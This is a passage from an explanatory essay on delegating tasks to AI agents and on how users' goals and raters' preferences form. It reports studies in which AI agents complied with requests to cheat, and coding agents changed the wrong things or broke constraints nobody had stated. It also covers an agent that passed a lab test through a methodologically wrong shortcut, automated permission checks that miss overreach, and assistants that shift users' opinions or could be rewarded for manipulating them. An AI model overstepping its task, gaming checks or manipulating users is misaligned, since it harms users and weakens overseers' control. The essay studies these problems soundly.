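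But independent readers judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest. Most of the disagreement was about partial cheating, which readers saw in 25% of the instructions and writers acknowledged in 10%. Some writers may have hinted at something they did not want to admit, although readers may also have mistaken clumsy wording for hints.

The researchers then recruited 975 people to act as the human agents, with a bonus for doing what the principal wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 42% of them complied when the principal asked them to cheat on every roll, compared with 93% for GPT-4. Study 4 used a tax game in which people reported money they had earned, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26% of the human agents and 61% of the machine agents complied. Like the worker who walks around the vase, many of the humans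 followed a norm of honesty that their instructions did not contain, even though it cost them money.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would stop the models from cheating. The three warnings were a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting them. They placed each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The warnings generally reduced compliance. The ban at the end of the user's request worked best, but it is also the hardest to use widely because somebody has to write a new one for every task.

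All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents respond to dishonest requests. The first two studies are less dated because they measured what people asked for and didn't involve a language model.

### Do agents ask, assume or stop?

When a principal accidentally leaves something out of an instruction, the agent can ask, make an assumption or stop. Researchers test which it does by taking a task with a known solution and removing part of the instruction.

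*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of unclear goals on 48 tasks, using five language models and four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input. Over 20,160 runs, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. They seldom asked for clarification, doing so on average in 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth.

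When the instruction left out the constraints, such as which files were off limits, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions. But in every completed run they broke at least one of the omitted rules. The scoring overstates the problem, since nobody can expect an agent to follow all the rules it was never given. Still, someone who delegated a task and only checked whether it was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

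*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had more opportunity to do damage. The researchers wrote 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release, and phrased each in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. Five combinations of model and harness worked through them without human approval. When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs and refused in at most 2.5%. The possible damage hardly affected whether they went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would reach a shared or live system.

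The agents were much better at asking which object the user meant than at asking what the user wanted. The less precisely an instruction identified its target, the more often agents asked about it. But as the user's intention became vaguer, the share of runs in which Claude Code asked a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% and then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that can see four branches can ask which one to delete, while a vague intention "gives it nothing concrete to ask about". The vaguest prompts also contained more hints that the system was live, which may have affected the result. If the explanation is right, agents ask less often once the goal becomes very vague, even though the user then most needs to think about it.

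Other results support this. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that replacing a detail with a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail could make them notice that something was missing. Huang and colleagues' agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but nobody answered the agents' questions in that benchmark. The researchers estimated that if every question had brought full information, success would have risen to 36.6% for missing goals and only 31.6% for ambiguous ones, probably because agents asked more often when there was no goal at all.

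How often agents ask questions also depends on how their developers and users set them up. In Pu and colleagues' tests, the share of runs in which an agent asked anything ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions described the user as waiting to answer, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. An agent told not to bother its user therefore decides more for itself.

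An agent that asks many questions may still fail to ask the right ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five hidden gaps, and gave them a tool for asking a simulated human questions. When given all the information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. One missed gap was enough to fail a task, so these figures understate how many gaps the models found. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% of the database tasks but found 61% of the gaps in them.

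When the same model saw only the written task and could not explore the database, it found 11% of the gaps. Most became apparent only during the work, so a principal could hardly have closed them all by thinking harder before delegating.

Developers can train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to do this, and it then solved more tasks. The improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. An agent called *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test and judged correctly whether it needed to ask in 83.95% of cases. None of these benchmarks included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may ask more sensibly.

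But in all these tests, somebody had already decided the right answer. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that did not have a single unambiguous answer, and the simulated user in Pu and colleagues' benchmark could consult the original instruction. The benchmarks therefore measure how well an agent recovers an existing intention. If the principal is undecided, a good question might prompt her to make up her mind, since people often discover their goals while using a system. It might equally lead her to accept whichever option the agent happened to mention first, and a benchmark of this kind could not score these outcomes differently.

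### Unstated and unsettled standards in a biology laboratory

Experts can know exactly how a job should be done and still fail to tell the agent. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate *discretion* as well as action, because the agent decides which procedure to follow. They call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

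In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

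These scientists had a clear criterion. Colleagues understood it without being told, but the test that decided whether the agent had passed did not include it. They could fix this by writing it down.

The same team also argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the output format. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the team would learn little about the agent from its success. She asked her colleagues, "What does cheating mean to us?" They could not choose a prompt until they had decided what they were trying to measure.

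In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made it process more text and so cost more to run. Passi and Singh see a wider dilemma. An agent given little guidance may misread the goal, but a user who has to spell out every important detail loses much of the benefit of delegating.

This example comes from one laboratory, and people who design tests have an unusual reason to withhold instructions. Most users would gladly let the agent have every hint. But biologists share stricter rules about method than most workplaces do about customer records, and even the ones here had to discuss what counted as doing the job properly.

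### Automated reviewers need a goal too

An automated check like the one in Claude Code can block plainly dangerous commands without knowing the user's goal. But to decide whether an agent has gone beyond its task, the check needs a statement of that task.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's check on software operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous permissions, and found that it missed most of the actions that went too far. To identify those actions, they listed by hand what the agent should change in each task and what it had to leave alone, and a program compared the lists with what had changed. An ordinary user writes no such lists, so the reviewer has to infer them from the same instruction the agent received.

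A reviewer model may also fill a gap in the instruction the same way the agent did, especially if the two models had similar training. It would then approve the action, and the user would see two systems agree on something she had never decided.

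## Do people work out what they want while using an AI system?

Clarifying questions work best when the user has an answer but hasn't given it. Some users have no answer yet and form one while reading the system's first attempt. Psychologists call preferences formed this way "constructed" and studied them long before chatbots existed.

### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of bets like this one:

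- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a risky bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the risky one pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

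This pattern is called a *preference reversal*, and it can cost people money. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the risky one at $7. A trader could sell her the risky bet for $7, let her swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4. She would have lost $3 and have neither bet. A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing between bets think more about their chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in 1979, partly by playing the bets for real money, but it persisted.

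Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that if people rank the same options differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, they are often constructing their preferences as they answer, and it is unclear in what sense those preferences existed before. Some preferences don't depend on how you ask, such as preferring $10 to $5.

A constructed preference can also look orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although this arbitrary number shifted their prices overall, nearly all of the students offered more for the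 keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects when they repeated the procedure with ordinary goods, so the keyboard prices probably exaggerate how easily people are swayed.

If an overseer gives consistent answers when shown the same records twice, that doesn't prove he knew what he wanted before using the agent. If the agent's first list gave the manager the idea of judging customers by age, he may then judge them by age every time.

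### Criteria that change during grading

People who evaluate AI outputs also form preferences as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals who build products on language models. They judged how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into automatic checks.

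The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most of it was. Another was unsure whether the model should be allowed to take names from hashtags, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

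One participant twice marked an output as bad without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. So even consistent grades may not show what the grader thinks.

These people spent about an hour on a task the researchers had given them. They might have settled on firm criteria if they had had more time or been working on their own products. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have been enough, because people were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. A teacher who does this has usually learned something, but it's less clear whether the two graders had when they changed "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns". They may have realised that their rule was too strict for tweets, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could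 manage.

The tool also suggested criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised at how well these matched what they wanted. One had expected fewer than the seven it suggested but, after deleting some, decided that the rest covered everything. Perhaps the tool put into words what these people already thought. They may also have found the suggestions reasonable and adopted them.

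Ordinary users behave similarly when they plan something. In *DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 12 people aged 20 to 27 used AI tools to design an interface for planning a trip and another for moving to a new city. All 12 began with a rough aim and worked out the rest after seeing a first result.

### A model of goals that form in conversation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned this process into a training method in *DiscoverLLM*. They describe a user who asks for a personal essay in "a unique tone" but can't say what kind of tone when the assistant asks. She finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant. She realises only after several more attempts that she wants an essay that reveals something personal but is emotionally restrained.

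In their formal model, *I*ₜ is the set of requirements the user has formed by turn *t* of the conversation. *R*(*I*ₜ) is the set of more specific requirements that she has not formed but would adopt if the conversation brought them up. After the assistant's response *r*ₜ, her requirements become:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*I*′ ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *I*′) = 1}

The function φ equals 1 if the response asks about the requirement *I*′ directly or shows her a draft that meets it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose she knows only that her poem should include a pet. A draft about a cat can make her realise that she wants a cat, which adds a requirement. If the response neither asks about nor meets any requirement in *R*(*I*ₜ), her requirements stay the same. She can only ask for what is already in *I*ₜ, so the question "what type of pet?" does not add a requirement.

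Kim and colleagues built simulated users on this model. They took existing stories, articles and drawings, had a language model list the requirements each one met, and arranged these requirements in a tree from general to specific. A simulated user starts with a few general requirements and discovers the specific ones below them. Near misses also contribute, so seeing several wrong animals can gradually lead the user to the right one. The assistant earns one point for each new requirement the user discovers and loses up to one point for a response that is too long.

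Training on this reward helped in most tests. On creative writing, the Qwen3-8B model scored 39.0% for discovered requirements with only a prompt about helping users discover their intent, while the best trained version scored 45.2%. On technical writing, a trained Llama model did no better than the original. A prompt alone sometimes lowered scores. Llama's score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0% because the model mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer. The simulation partly explains this result, since it makes open questions useless by design, whereas real people can sometimes answer a question they had never considered.

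The researchers also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted model. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants said the trained model seemed to have anticipated what they were thinking.

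Kim and colleagues assume that users *discover* requirements they were already disposed to accept. They acknowledge that real users may instead *construct* their intentions entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. The assistant can't talk a simulated user into anything outside her fixed tree of requirements, but a real person has no such tree that anyone could check. When a real user says "yes, a cat", she may be recognising a wish she already had or forming a new one.

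The model also assumes that users never abandon a requirement. Kim and colleagues checked this against the 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four. But we would also expect few reversals if writers had adopted the assistant's ideas, because they would have had no earlier wish to return to.

### Settled and unsettled intent in existing systems

An open detail can call for quite different treatment depending on why it is open. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) classified the systems described in 198 research papers on human-AI interaction by six properties of the intent each system acts on: how abstract it is, what kind of gap it leaves, how committed the user is to it, how directly the user expresses it, who shaped it, and how long the system goes on acting on it.

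There are three kinds of gap, which the example of the manager with the customer records illustrates. He may not care what the agent calls the backup file. This gap is *underconstrained*, and the agent can pick any sensible name. He may want to keep every school on the list but have forgotten to say so. This intent is *underexpressed*, and the agent can recover it by asking him to confirm or correct its interpretation. He may have no view on how to handle customers who last bought something three years ago, but would accept some options and reject others if he saw them. This intent is *indeterminate*, and he will form it during the interaction.

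Most of the systems deal with underconstrained or indeterminate intent. When the user is undecided, the systems typically generate several options and let the user choose, much as Kim and colleagues trained their models to do. Ram and colleagues conclude that the options help determine what the user ends up wanting: "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." They inferred this from how the systems work and did not test it on users.

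Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, and few record which part of a joint decision came from the user. Ram and colleagues warn that people may come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. A log might show that the manager approved deleting everyone inactive for three years, but not that the agent proposed the three-year limit and that he had never thought of one.

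### Approval by a standard the proposal helped to form

An overseer's approval is good evidence that a system did well if the overseer would have refused something worse. That is much less certain when the system's proposal helped form the standard the overseer uses to judge it.

Suppose a firm shows 100 managers an AI agent's list of customers to delete, sorted by date of last purchase, and 90 approve it. It shows another 100 managers a second agent's very different list, sorted by revenue, and 90 approve that too. If most managers would have approved whichever list they saw first, the firm can't infer from these approvals which list was better, or whether either was any good. The approvals show only that the managers found nothing to object to in the list they saw.

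The approval is still useful evidence, because an overseer rarely forms the whole standard while reviewing the output. If the manager already firmly intended to keep anyone with an unpaid invoice, and he checked the list for them, his approval is decent evidence that it contains no such customers. It is weak evidence that three years was the right limit.

Criteria drift can also make a system seem to improve when it hasn't, if people track only the share of good grades. When a grader relaxes the rule "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns", an output in which 80% of the extracted items are proper nouns goes from failing to passing. EvalGen turns the grader's criteria into automatic checks, so a standard relaxed after a few outputs could be applied to thousands more.

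### How far AI systems shift people's views

The managers and their lists are imaginary, but researchers have tested whether an AI system's suggestions change what people think. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set up to suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

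People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in its favour, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some people probably accepted the assistant's sentences to finish quickly, since the effect was largest among fast writers. But their own opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Most people did not notice the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

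GPT-3 is now very old, and the researchers deliberately gave it a strong slant. They also measured opinions only once, minutes after the writing, so the shift may have faded. Some of the same researchers later found the effect again on more divisive issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, describes two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported the paper's publication in March 2026.

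The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift, as Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments for the same position, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people who help to write an opinion come to see it as theirs. An overseer who edits an agent's plan before approving it may come to see the plan as theirs in the same way, although these experiments did not involve oversight.

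The researchers chose the slant in those experiments, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values.

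Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases in which users handed over their value judgments or decisions were even rarer. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development. When users handed over value judgments, they nearly always asked for a verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer.

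These rates measure *potential* influence. The researchers couldn't see what users had valued beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether a user who asked if her partner was treating her badly would have reached the same judgment anyway. In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that users had done something they later regretted, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and later feeling that "it wasn't me". They found no clear case in the week's data of a user adopting an inauthentic value judgment, but they could only have detected one if the user had said so in the same conversation. So we know that people sometimes let an AI system make value judgments for them, but not how often this changes what they value.

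### When drafts help people think

People can still reasonably work out a goal with an AI system's help. Kim and colleagues draw on decades of research on writers and designers, who often come to understand a problem by trying out solutions. An architect's client may not know that she wants morning light in the kitchen until she sees a plan without it. If overseers had to set every criterion in advance, they would often choose the wrong ones and have to ignore what they learned from the output.

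Influence from a person can be just as strong. A human assistant who gave the manager a list sorted by date would also have made him think about age. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else need not be harmful, and they do not count helping a user clarify her own values as distortion.

The essay writer in *DiscoverLLM* seems to have learned something about herself. She rejected several drafts, for opposite reasons, before she accepted one, so she was not simply adopting whatever the assistant proposed. The people who wrote about social media may have learned something too, since the assistant could have raised points they had missed. But their views shifted in whichever direction the researchers had picked, and most of them did not know there was one. An overseer's change of mind could resemble either case, so a test to distinguish them would help.

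### Does the user endorse the goal later?

One test is to ask people afterwards whether they are happy with the goal they ended up with. They know more by then, and they have a better claim than anyone else to say what they value. The users who regretted sending messages Claude wrote show that people can sometimes tell when a choice was not really theirs.

Unfortunately, users' endorsement can also be a product of the AI system's influence. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had come to believe something false and acted on it kept believing it. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share was below average where users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that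 were not their own, probably because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret. Users seem to object to an influence when they notice it. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why a user's later endorsement can fail, even in principle, to show that an AI system served her well. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She sincerely approves of what the assistant did, though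 at the start she would have been horrified by it.

Formally, they represent a person's state of mind by θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change over time. The reward function *R*_θ gives the value of each event as judged from that state. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. In his original state, he values each exposure at −100, and as a believer he values it at +100. The value of showing him such material three times then depends on which Bob does the judging:

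| Whose judgment counts | Value of three exposures |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A system that maximised final approval would therefore convert Bob as soon as it could. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where people judge an output after seeing it. They show that such training can reward a system for influencing people, but not that it always does. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite users' dependence. They found that selecting the answers it scored highest made little difference to how common disempowering responses were.

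Judging by the person's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. And an undecided overseer has no original preference to go back to on the points he hasn't settled.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or rules out too much. The most cautious one allows a system to act only if every version of the person that could result would consider the action at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. They also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with exactly the same numbers. If Bob were learning to enjoy difficult music, we might be glad the system had persisted. Nobody can tell these cases apart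 by calculating from Bob's preferences alone, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

### Would a different first draft have led to a different goal?

To test how people arrived at their goals, researchers could also randomly give them different first drafts for the same task, let them revise freely, and compare the goals they end up with. If nearly everyone reached the same goal, they probably had something in mind that guided them. If the final goals stayed close to the first drafts, the drafts did much to shape those goals.

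In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, which had roughly this form, people's opinions depended partly on which assistant they got. But the share who called social media good rose by only 10 percentage points, so most people would probably have given a similar answer anyway. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues varied the first output in this way, so their results cannot show whether people discovered their criteria or picked them up from the output.

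A goal that depends on the first draft may still be harmless. An assistant that mentions a cat first has not manipulated a poet who would have been equally happy with a dog. Some philosophers argue that a person can make such a goal her own by committing to it. The dependence matters more when the goal affects other people or when the system's developer gains from one of the outcomes. A storage company's agent that always proposes keeping old records would deserve more suspicion than one that picks its first proposal at random.

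Agreement also doesn't prove that people found the goal by themselves. Kim and colleagues found that the options language models generate are often too similar to help users explore. If every draft comes from the same model, people may agree on a goal because they never saw an alternative. To rule this out, the drafts would need to differ widely, and some people would need to get no draft. Carroll and colleagues define influence by that last comparison, saying that a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have without it. But under this definition, any help, good or bad, that gets an undecided person to a decision counts as influence.

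An experiment like this can show how strongly first drafts affect a group, but not what a particular overseer would have chosen had he seen a different draft first. The nearest substitute is to show him a serious alternative after he has approved the first proposal and ask him to choose again. If the manager sees the list sorted by revenue and can explain why he still prefers the one sorted by date, his approval is stronger evidence of what he wants. The evidence is still imperfect, because the first list may have shaped the standard he uses to judge the alternative.

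## Do the ratings used to train AI systems record preferences the raters hold?

Raters for an AI developer work through one comparison after another, often on questions that somebody else asked, whereas the manager can take as long as he likes to compare two lists of his own customers. The developer records each choice as a preference, although the rater may have formed that preference on the spot or have none.

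### How ratings train a model

RLHF usually has three stages. First, a language model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and raters say which they prefer. Second, the developers use these choices to train a reward model, which can score any response. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The raters never see these new responses.

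Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) is the score of response A, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, then:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. The formula predicts that raters choose A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

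The formula allows for raters sometimes choosing the lower-scoring response by mistake, especially when the scores are close. But it assumes that the same set of scores underlies everybody's choices.

### Three firm opinions and three coins

Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job, and a model writes a blunt reply (A), a detailed reply (B) and a sympathetic reply (C). Three raters with firm views rank them as follows:

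| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Each reply wins three of its six comparisons, so the formula's best fit gives all three the same score.

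Suppose these people are replaced by three raters who have no opinion and toss a coin for every choice. A single round may come out uneven, but over many rounds each reply wins about half its comparisons. The formula again gives all three replies the same score.

A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell these groups apart, but should handle them differently. If people firmly disagree, the model should perhaps ask the user what kind of advice she wants, whereas if nobody cares, any of the replies will do.

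The developer could still identify the first group from the raw votes, because each pair splits two to one in a steady pattern. This would not work for two raters with opposite rankings, one preferring A to B to C and the other C to B to A, because their votes on every pair would split evenly, just as they do with coins. To tell these raters from coin-tossers, the developer would have to put the same questions to the same raters again. Those with firm views would repeat their answers, while the coin-tossers would repeat theirs only about half the time.

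### Five reasons why ratings vary

Real ratings vary for several reasons at once. To fix the problem, a developer has to know which reason is causing it.

| Reason | If the same rater judges again | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Random error, such as a misclick | Usually the same answer | Collecting more ratings |
| Disagreement between people | The same answer | Recording the split, or training for different users |
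| Different readings of the question | The same answer | Clearer instructions |
| Constructed preference | Depends on wording, order or what comes to mind | Asking in a different way |
| Non-attitude | Close to random | Leaving the rating out |

When raters interpret a question differently, their answers are easy to mistake for disagreement. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical, so they might choose different responses even if they want exactly the same things from an AI system. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each rater would apply their own interpretation consistently.

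The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same questions at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Later survey researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that answers shift a good deal when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

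John Zaller gave a different explanation of unstable answers in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people hold many considerations about an issue, some conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater who values both brevity and thoroughness might favour a short response just after reading a rambling one, and a long response after a curt one. Her answers vary, but they still give some information about what she values. This is close to what Slovic meant by constructing a preference.

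### When raters disagree with each other

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. The prompt was unclear in about a fifth of the disputes in each dataset. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. The model described itself in the voice of a server in one response and displayed a command line and waited for input in the other, both of which are sensible readings of the prompt.

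Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from differences in what people want, not from mistakes. They are probably right that few raters made mistakes. But even when there is a plausible reason to choose the longer response, the rater may not have had that reason. To find out whether she likes long responses or just happened to pick one, researchers would need to see her judge more pairs like it.

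The researchers also found that standard reward models score the two responses about as far apart when raters disagree as when they agree. In the example of the three replies, disagreement led to equal scores. Real reward models probably differ because they have few votes on any one response and have to estimate its score from features it shares with others, such as length. They can then give one side of a dispute a much higher score. Language models used as judges behave similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the disputed pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed.

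*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives. It includes who the rater is, what she takes the question to mean, and random lapses. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who can't afford college without the grant.

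They prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a rater prefers a response to the alternatives. Each reply about quitting a job has a Borda count of one half, whether the raters have firm preferences or toss a coin. The count measures how often people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. A rater who has no opinion also has the same effect on the count as one who has thought about both responses and finds them equally good.

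### When raters disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked in two existing datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

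Ghafouri and colleagues called two ratings of similar items inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, people rated 136 of 683 similar pairs inconsistently in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both percentages include many cases in which a person could reasonably give different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses. In nearly all the others, the person had rated different responses to the same prompt, and one response may have been better. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked about teenagers.

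The other three pairs in PluriHarms were requests for the same thing in different words, so they are a fairer test. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. But the two versions may not have seemed equivalent to everyone, since one was about rapidly increasing the reactor's reactivity and the other was about maximising its power output.

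In PRISM, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs down to 44 in which the same person had given different scores to exactly the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these by hand:

- They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes. One person rated a model's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
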